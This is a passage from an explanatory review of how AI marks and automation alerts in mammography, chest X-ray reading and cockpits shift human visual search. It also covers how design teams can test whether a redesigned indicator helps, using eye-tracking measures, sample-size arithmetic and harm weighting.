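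Older computer-aided detection systems brought little benefit in practice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which Kunar and colleagues trained people without medical experience to search mammograms. Participants found more cancers when a mark was correct, but missed many more when a mark was in the wrong place or the system had failed to mark the cancer.

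Kunar also describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people searched an image before the computer's marks appeared. In that first search, they covered less of the image than people who had no computer help. They may have expected the marks to show whatever they missed. If so, a cue can reduce checking even before it appears.

Studies of current AI marks have more mixed results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, with and without an approved AI system. The system scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that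 imitated AI output. Their eye-movement results come from the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked a lesion.

| Effect of the marks | Mammograms, 12 readers | Chest X-rays, 3 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the lesion | Rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | Rose by 1.3 seconds |
| Share of the breast or lungs covered | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% | Rose by 10.5 percentage points |
| Time before the first look at the lesion | No reliable difference | Fell by 1.3 seconds |
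| Reading time | No reliable difference | Rose by 4.9 seconds |

In both studies, radiologists looked longer at lesions when they were marked. The marks led them to cover less of the rest of the image in one study, but they covered more of it in the X-ray study. The order of the X-ray sessions may explain some of this difference. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have searched more thoroughly the first time because the images were new. Matsumoto and colleagues had also told them that the AI's sensitivity and specificity were only 80%, which gave them a reason to check elsewhere.

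The radiologists in the mammogram study were more accurate overall with the marks. Their area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case. They also caught 87.2% of the cancers with the marks and 81.7% without them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Gommers and colleagues therefore call the search more efficient, which seems fair for these cases.

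Half of the women in the study had cancer, whereas fewer than 1% do in ordinary screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, notes that this high share may have affected how the radiologists searched. The overall figures also combine cancers that the AI marked with any that it missed, so a larger gain on marked cancers could hide a small loss on unmarked ones.

The chest X-rays give limited evidence of that loss. Twelve of them had a lesion but no box. One radiologist, with five years of experience, judged only two of these correctly in the session with boxes, but eight in the session without. The other two radiologists did slightly better with boxes, getting eight correct instead of seven and seven instead of five. Three readers are too few to show how common a drop like the first radiologist's is, but averaging their results would have hidden it.

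### False alarms and reassuring silence

People learn from experience how much attention to give an alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) separates two kinds of dependence. Compliance means responding when the alert sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When the alert misses real events, reliance falls.

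False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours and its alarm detects every failure, but also sounds by mistake once every 50 hours. In 1,000 hours, the pilot hears 21 alarms, and only one is real. If the designer raises the alarm's threshold until there are only two false alarms, one alarm in three is real, but the alarm may also miss some failures.

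A pilot who has heard 20 false alarms has good reason to finish another task before responding to the next alarm. That alarm can still take attention from the task, because a sudden flash or sound may draw a glance even from a pilot who no longer believes it. Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms worsened people's tracking and working memory.

When a cue is reliable, people check less in the absence of an alert. This is sensible if the system monitors everything that could go wrong. But suppose an alarm detects engine faults almost perfectly and has no sensor for a wrong altitude setting. Its silence is good evidence that the engines are working, but a supervisor who has gone years without a problem may also take it as evidence that the altitude is set correctly.

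Gommers made a similar observation about AI scores in the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. A low score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases, while a high score led them to look again. This saves time when the score is right, but if the AI gives a cancer a low score, the same reassurance makes the radiologist less likely to find it.

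Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, compared several cues in an augmented-reality headset. The most effective cue was also the one people were most likely to follow blindly when it was wrong. In Warden's later experiments, showing two cues together generally led to faster and more accurate searches than showing one, but in the combined data it also led to slightly more errors when the cues were wrong.

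### Ways to reduce the cost

A more precise cue should shorten the search and leave more time for everything else. But Warden cites work by Greenwood and Parasuraman suggesting that a small cue pointing exactly at the target works best when it is nearly always right, while a larger, vaguer one works better when it is often wrong, because people keep their attention spread more widely. Precise cues therefore suit an automated indicator with a fixed position, since a frame around a mode label can't mark the wrong place. They are riskier for a system that has to guess where the problem is.

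Designers can also make the cue less intense, since the animated box in Imbert and colleagues' radar experiment worked as well as the more intrusive designs. But if people have to request a cue, they may often go without it. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the computer's marks, they asked for them on only 34% of trials.

Kunar had more success when she delayed the marks. In her second experiment, everyone searched the mammogram first and then saw the marks. They missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared with the image, without raising more false alarms. The participants were not radiologists, and 10% of the images contained a cancer, far more than in screening. A delay is also less suitable in a cockpit than for a still image, because a fire warning can't wait until the pilot has finished scanning.

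Colcombe found that likelihood alerts, which have an intermediate level for less certain warnings, did not remove the harm that frequent alerts did to other tasks. Showing how certain the automation is may help people decide when to check it, but a pilot still has to attend to an uncertain alert to learn that it is uncertain.

Showing people evidence they can check may work better than showing them a level of confidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each of the 24 X-rays came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could open a card that named the region to inspect and the features to look for. When the AI was wrong, this group looked back and forth between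 the recommendation and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray.

The card led people to return to the raw data, which few other designs have done. But it directed them to the part of the image relevant to the AI's claim. It could help them discover that the AI was wrong about fluid in the lower chest without making them more likely to find an unrelated tumour higher up.

Experiencing a surprise might also teach people to keep looking elsewhere. In the pooled flight data, pilots without a head-up display missed fewer later surprises than first ones, but pilots with a head-up display did not improve. One surprise may not have a lasting effect either, because knowing that an event is possible evidently doesn't stop people from missing it when it is rare. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target they knew could appear. They missed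 7% of targets when half of the search displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

The results of Yeh and Wickens suggest that people keep searching more widely when they regularly experience a cue's errors. Designers would not make a cockpit alert wrong a quarter of the time to get this effect, because that would also reduce the alert's benefit. An instructor could include such errors in simulator training, although Yeh and Wickens did not test whether the wider search would last once the cue became reliable again.

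### When restored looking is captured looking

Suppose a flashing border leads pilots to spend two more minutes an hour looking at the mode label and two fewer looking outside. Researchers will report this same shift as restored checking if they count looks at the label, or as captured attention if they count looks through the windshield.

The two descriptions always go together when people have a fixed amount of looking time to divide and each look takes as long as before. In that case, the change is worthwhile only if the extra looks at the label prevent more harm than the lost looks outside would have prevented. Taking two minutes of looking away from the runway during a landing could do great harm, even though taking the same share from an empty sky in cruise would do little.

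A redesign can avoid this trade-off by making the task easier. Pilots in Iani and Wickens's study flew more accurately with the tunnel guidance and were also more likely to notice the storm on the map. A clearer label can help in a similar way on a smaller scale, because people can read it faster and make more checks in the same time.

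## How to test whether a redesign helps

A redesigned indicator can attract more looks without helping anyone catch a failure. To find out whether it is an improvement, a design team has to count the automation failures people catch and the other events they miss, and compare both with the old design. A sensible order for the work is:

1. Record how people look at the present display during ordinary work.
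2. Predict how the new layout will change this, including which areas will get fewer looks.
3. Change the indicator's position and its appearance separately.
4. Measure looking, detection of automation failures, and detection of unexpected events elsewhere.

### Recording the baseline

Baseline recordings show whether supervisors miss failures because they don't look at the indicator, which is the problem that a move could solve.

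Four measures are useful here. A glance means one visit of the eyes to an area, however many fixations it includes.

- Percent dwell time shows how much of a person's looking the indicator takes up and, after a redesign, which areas have lost time to it.
- Glance frequency shows how many separate chances a person has to notice a failure.
- The longest interval without a look shows how long a failure could go unseen. Mumaw and Billman call the time between looks at an area its neglect latency, and point out that pilots need to look more often when readings are changing quickly.
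- Time to first look shows how soon after a particular event the eyes reach the indicator.

The longest interval between glances can reveal a difference that dwell time and glance frequency do not. Suppose two supervisors each glance at a gauge 30 times in ten minutes, for one second each time. Both have a dwell time of 5% and a frequency of three glances a minute. But one looks every 20 seconds, while the other makes all 30 glances in the first five minutes and would miss any failure that began and ended in the last five.

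Time to first look needs a baseline too, because people sometimes reach an indicator on a routine check just after it changes. If failures start at random moments and do nothing to attract the eyes, the average wait for a look is:

average wait = mean of (gap²) / (2 × mean gap)

If people glance at an indicator every 20 seconds, the average wait between the start of a failure and the next glance is 10 seconds. If the gaps between glances alternate between 5 and 35 seconds, the mean gap is the same, but the average wait is 15.6 seconds because a failure is more likely to start during a long gap. If a flashing border cuts the wait from 10 seconds to 2, it is drawing people's eyes.

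People who never look at the indicator have no first-look time, so the average leaves them out. If half the participants look after two seconds and the rest never look, the average is two seconds, which makes a poor design seem good. The team should also report how many people looked before the failure would have done harm.

The longest interval tends to grow with the length of the recording, so the team should compare recordings of equal length. People may also look at a new indicator just because it is new, so it is better to measure after they have worked with it for a while.

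### Comparing layouts in software

Before paying for a simulator study, the team can rule out poor layouts with one of several software tools that use the SEEV and N-SEEV calculations described earlier. *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) reviews tools and simulations for cockpits.

The Automation Design Advisor Tool compares designs for a flight management system, the computer that pilots program with their route. The designer enters where a change appears, how much it stands out, how often it happens, how important it is and how busy the pilot will be. The tool estimates how likely pilots are to notice the change and how long they will take. It also scores other features, such as the wording and the complexity of the procedures.

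The tool's developers compared its procedure scores with an experiment in which people learned to use two systems. The tool scored the newer system 27% higher, and people learned that system's procedures about 33% better. This is encouraging, but the developers did not directly test the tool's estimates of noticing. For those, they relied on earlier studies in which SEEV and N-SEEV predictions had correlated above 0.60 with real scanning and noticing.

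Another program, CASCaS, simulates a pilot's scanning and decisions. In a test with an advanced flight management display, it accounted for 85% of the variance in scanning. But it predicted that pilots in cruise would look at the display for an average of 3.2 seconds at a time, and they looked for 5.7. A team that relied on this prediction would underestimate by 44% how long pilots look away from everything else.

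Researchers also used CASCaS to predict when a pilot would stop checking the vertical part of proposed routes after a long series without errors. It predicted that the pilot would stop by the 13th of 24 routes and therefore miss an error in the last one. The one pilot they tested did stop at about that point but later resumed checking some routes. On the last route, he opened the right page but still missed the error. CASCaS had predicted the miss for the wrong reason, so a designer who relied on the prediction might have made the page easier to reach, which would not have helped this pilot.

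Other tools are meant to make SEEV easier to use. *SEEV Modeler* (Rheem, Steelman and Gutzwiller, 2021) presents a prototype with a graphical interface, which fitted eye movements in driving scenarios about as well as earlier mathematical versions did. Feuerstack and Wortelen adapted a similar tool for ship-monitoring displays so that experts from different backgrounds could produce predictions (*Revealing Differences in Designers’ and Users’ Perspectives*).

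Some recent programs simulate a person searching. *Modeling Adaptive Visual Search in Semantically Hierarchical Layouts* (2026) covers layouts such as menus and grouped lists, and *Simulating Human Audiovisual Search Behavior* (2026) covers searches that use both sight and hearing. These programs can help a designer find layouts that would confuse someone who is already searching, but not predict whether a supervisor will decide to check an indicator. The layout model, for example, doesn't represent differences in motivation, and a supervisor who trusts the automation may have little motivation to check.

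Designers still need to test a redesign with people to learn whether they check the indicators without a prompt, notice a real surprise and understand what they see. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues recommended using models to identify likely problems, then running simulator trials to check the models' predictions.

### Changing position and appearance separately

If a team moves a label and adds a flashing border at the same time, it can't tell which change helped. It needs to test the original display, one with only the label moved, one with only the border added, and one with both changes. In the earlier invented example, the two changes together prevented far more misses than either did alone. A team that tested only one change at a time would not have found this.

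Moving an indicator also changes its surroundings, which affects how noticeable it is, so the team should adjust its brightness or background until it stands out about equally in both positions.

With 20 people using each of the four versions, 40 people have the old position and 40 have the new one. The same 80 people can also be compared 40 against 40 on appearance. Testing whether the effect of one change depends on the other takes about four times as many people as testing the effect of either change, if the effects are the same size.

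### What a fixation does not prove

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point, but Mumaw and Billman list several reasons why the person's attention may be elsewhere. A pilot may be daydreaming or trying to understand a complicated radio message. Pilots can also detect a moving scale from the corner of the eye, so they may notice it without fixating on it.

In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had 24 drivers follow a car on a closed road while reading text messages on a head-up display. The drivers also called out when they saw the car's brake light, a child-sized mannequin or a small target beside the road. Eye recordings were available for 38 of the events they missed completely, and the drivers had looked at 33 of these. In Li and colleagues' air traffic task, by contrast, students had never looked at three quarters of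 the warnings they failed to record.

The count of 33 misses may be too high. Twenty-nine involved the brake light, on a car about 150 metres ahead. At that distance, one degree of visual angle covers 2.6 metres, which is wider than the car. The messages lay over the same part of the view, so a driver reading one could have seemed to be looking at the light. A team testing an indicator on a head-up display will have the same problem.

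Gaze data are more useful for identifying who monitors well than for telling whether someone caught a particular event. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and Cabrall, 2018) analysed data from 86 people watching six dials. People who more often looked at a dial as its pointer crossed the limit also detected more crossings (r = 0.78). For individual crossings, the link between looking and detection was much weaker (r = 0.31). The researchers also blanked the screen every 90 seconds and asked people to report the state of the dials. Those answers were only weakly related to detection, perhaps because they depended on memory.

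Even a pilot who notices a mode change may not know what it means. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend measuring what pilots understand and do, as well as where they look. In the 747 experiment, for example, the researchers tested whether pilots knew enough to respond correctly by asking them how each vertical mode behaves. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best evidence, because a pilot who takes it has usually noticed and understood the problem.

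Combining gaze with detection gives the team a better idea of what a redesign has done:

| Looks at the indicator | Automation failures caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | More | People check more often, and the extra checks help |
| More | No change | People look but do not notice or understand the failure |
| No change | More | People learn more from each look |
| Fewer | More | People read it faster or notice changes from the corner of the eye |

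### One first surprise per person

Once an unexpected event has happened, people know that it can happen again. In the flight data that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 50% of first unexpected events outside the aircraft but only 23% of later ones. Highway displays probably inflated the 50% figure. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of both first and later events, although differences between the studies may have hidden an effect.

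Each person can react to a first surprise only once, so the team needs a separate group for each design. It also needs separate groups for automation failures and outside events if it wants to measure first reactions to both.

Accident records can't easily replace these trials. Wickens and colleagues hoped to include such records in their 2009 analysis, but the pilots had eventually noticed the problem in nearly all the relevant accidents. The records therefore gave no useful miss rate, and they seldom showed when the pilots had noticed the problem.

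Suppose 12 pilots use a new design and four of them miss the first automation failure, a miss rate of 33%. The standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.333 × 0.667 / 12) = 0.136

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 27 percentage points either way, for a range of 7% to 60%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 14% to 61%. The true miss rate might therefore be anywhere from one pilot in seven to more than half. Even a perfect result would leave doubt, because if the true miss rate were 22%, all 12 pilots would still catch the failure about one time in twenty.

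Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would take about 85 people. Comparing two designs takes more people, especially when the difference is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed automation failures from 60% to 30%, the team needs about 40 people per group. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in missed outside events from 27% to 36%, the difference found in the pooled head-up display data, it needs about 410 per group.

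A trial large enough to show the benefit can thus be ten times too small to show the harm. With 40 people per group, a measured rise of 9 percentage points in missed outside events has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The team could truthfully report no significant increase, but that would be poor evidence that the redesign was safe. In their 2013 review, Wickens and colleagues criticised the same reasoning in a study that compared a pilot simulation with four crews. The researchers had found no significant difference, but with so few crews even a large difference might not have been significant.

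Giving each person several failures helps less than it seems. Ten failures for each of 12 people make 120 observations, but someone who misses one failure is more likely to miss others. If the correlation between a person's responses is 0.3, the 120 observations provide only as much information as about 32 independent ones. Most of them also come after the person's first failure, so they don't show how people respond to a first surprise.

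Researchers can get much larger samples with short online tasks. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, published in 2025, tested about 25,000 people with one critical trial each. In one experiment, 29% of those shown an unexpected red line said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side it had been on, 64% of this group answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone in the group either knew the answer or guessed at random, about 27% of them had seen something. In another experiment, 7% of people shown no unexpected object said they had noticed one.

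A team that relies on a yes-or-no question about whether pilots noticed an event may count too many misses, because a pilot with only a faint impression of it may say no. The team can ask a specific follow-up question and include some runs with no event, to see how often people report one anyway. But a faint impression that a pilot doesn't mention may not lead to any action either, so what the pilot does matters more for safety than what they report.

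### Weighing the two kinds of miss

Suppose a redesign cuts missed automation failures by 30 percentage points and raises missed outside events by 9. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of event happens and how much harm a miss does. Let F be the number of events per 1,000 hours and H the average harm from missing one, with *a* for automation failures and *o* for outside events:

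net benefit = 0.30 × Fₐ × Hₐ − 0.09 × Fₒ × Hₒ

The redesign helps overall only if the frequency of automation failures multiplied by their harm (Fₐ × Hₐ) is more than 0.3 times the same product for outside events (Fₒ × Hₒ). The 0.3 threshold comes from 0.09 / 0.30.

Suppose the automation fails twice in 1,000 hours and each missed failure does 1 unit of harm. An outside event happens once in 1,000 hours, and missing it does 10 units. The ratio is 2 / 10, or 0.2, so the redesign does more harm than good. It prevents more than six times as many misses as it causes, but it prevents 0.6 units of harm and adds 0.9. If a missed automation failure did 2 units of harm, the ratio would be 0.4 and the redesign would prevent more harm than it adds.

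The frequencies have to come from operating records, because experimenters make failures far more common than they are in real work. The break-even ratio also depends on how precisely the team has measured the two changes. With 40 people per group, the true rise could be 29 points instead of the measured 9. The redesign would then be worthwhile only if automation failures mattered almost as much as outside events, even if the 30-point benefit were exact.

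The ratio can also differ between phases of flight. If it is 2 in cruise and 0.1 during landing, and the two changes in miss rates are the same in both phases, a flashing border is worth using in cruise, but the designer should switch it off for landing.
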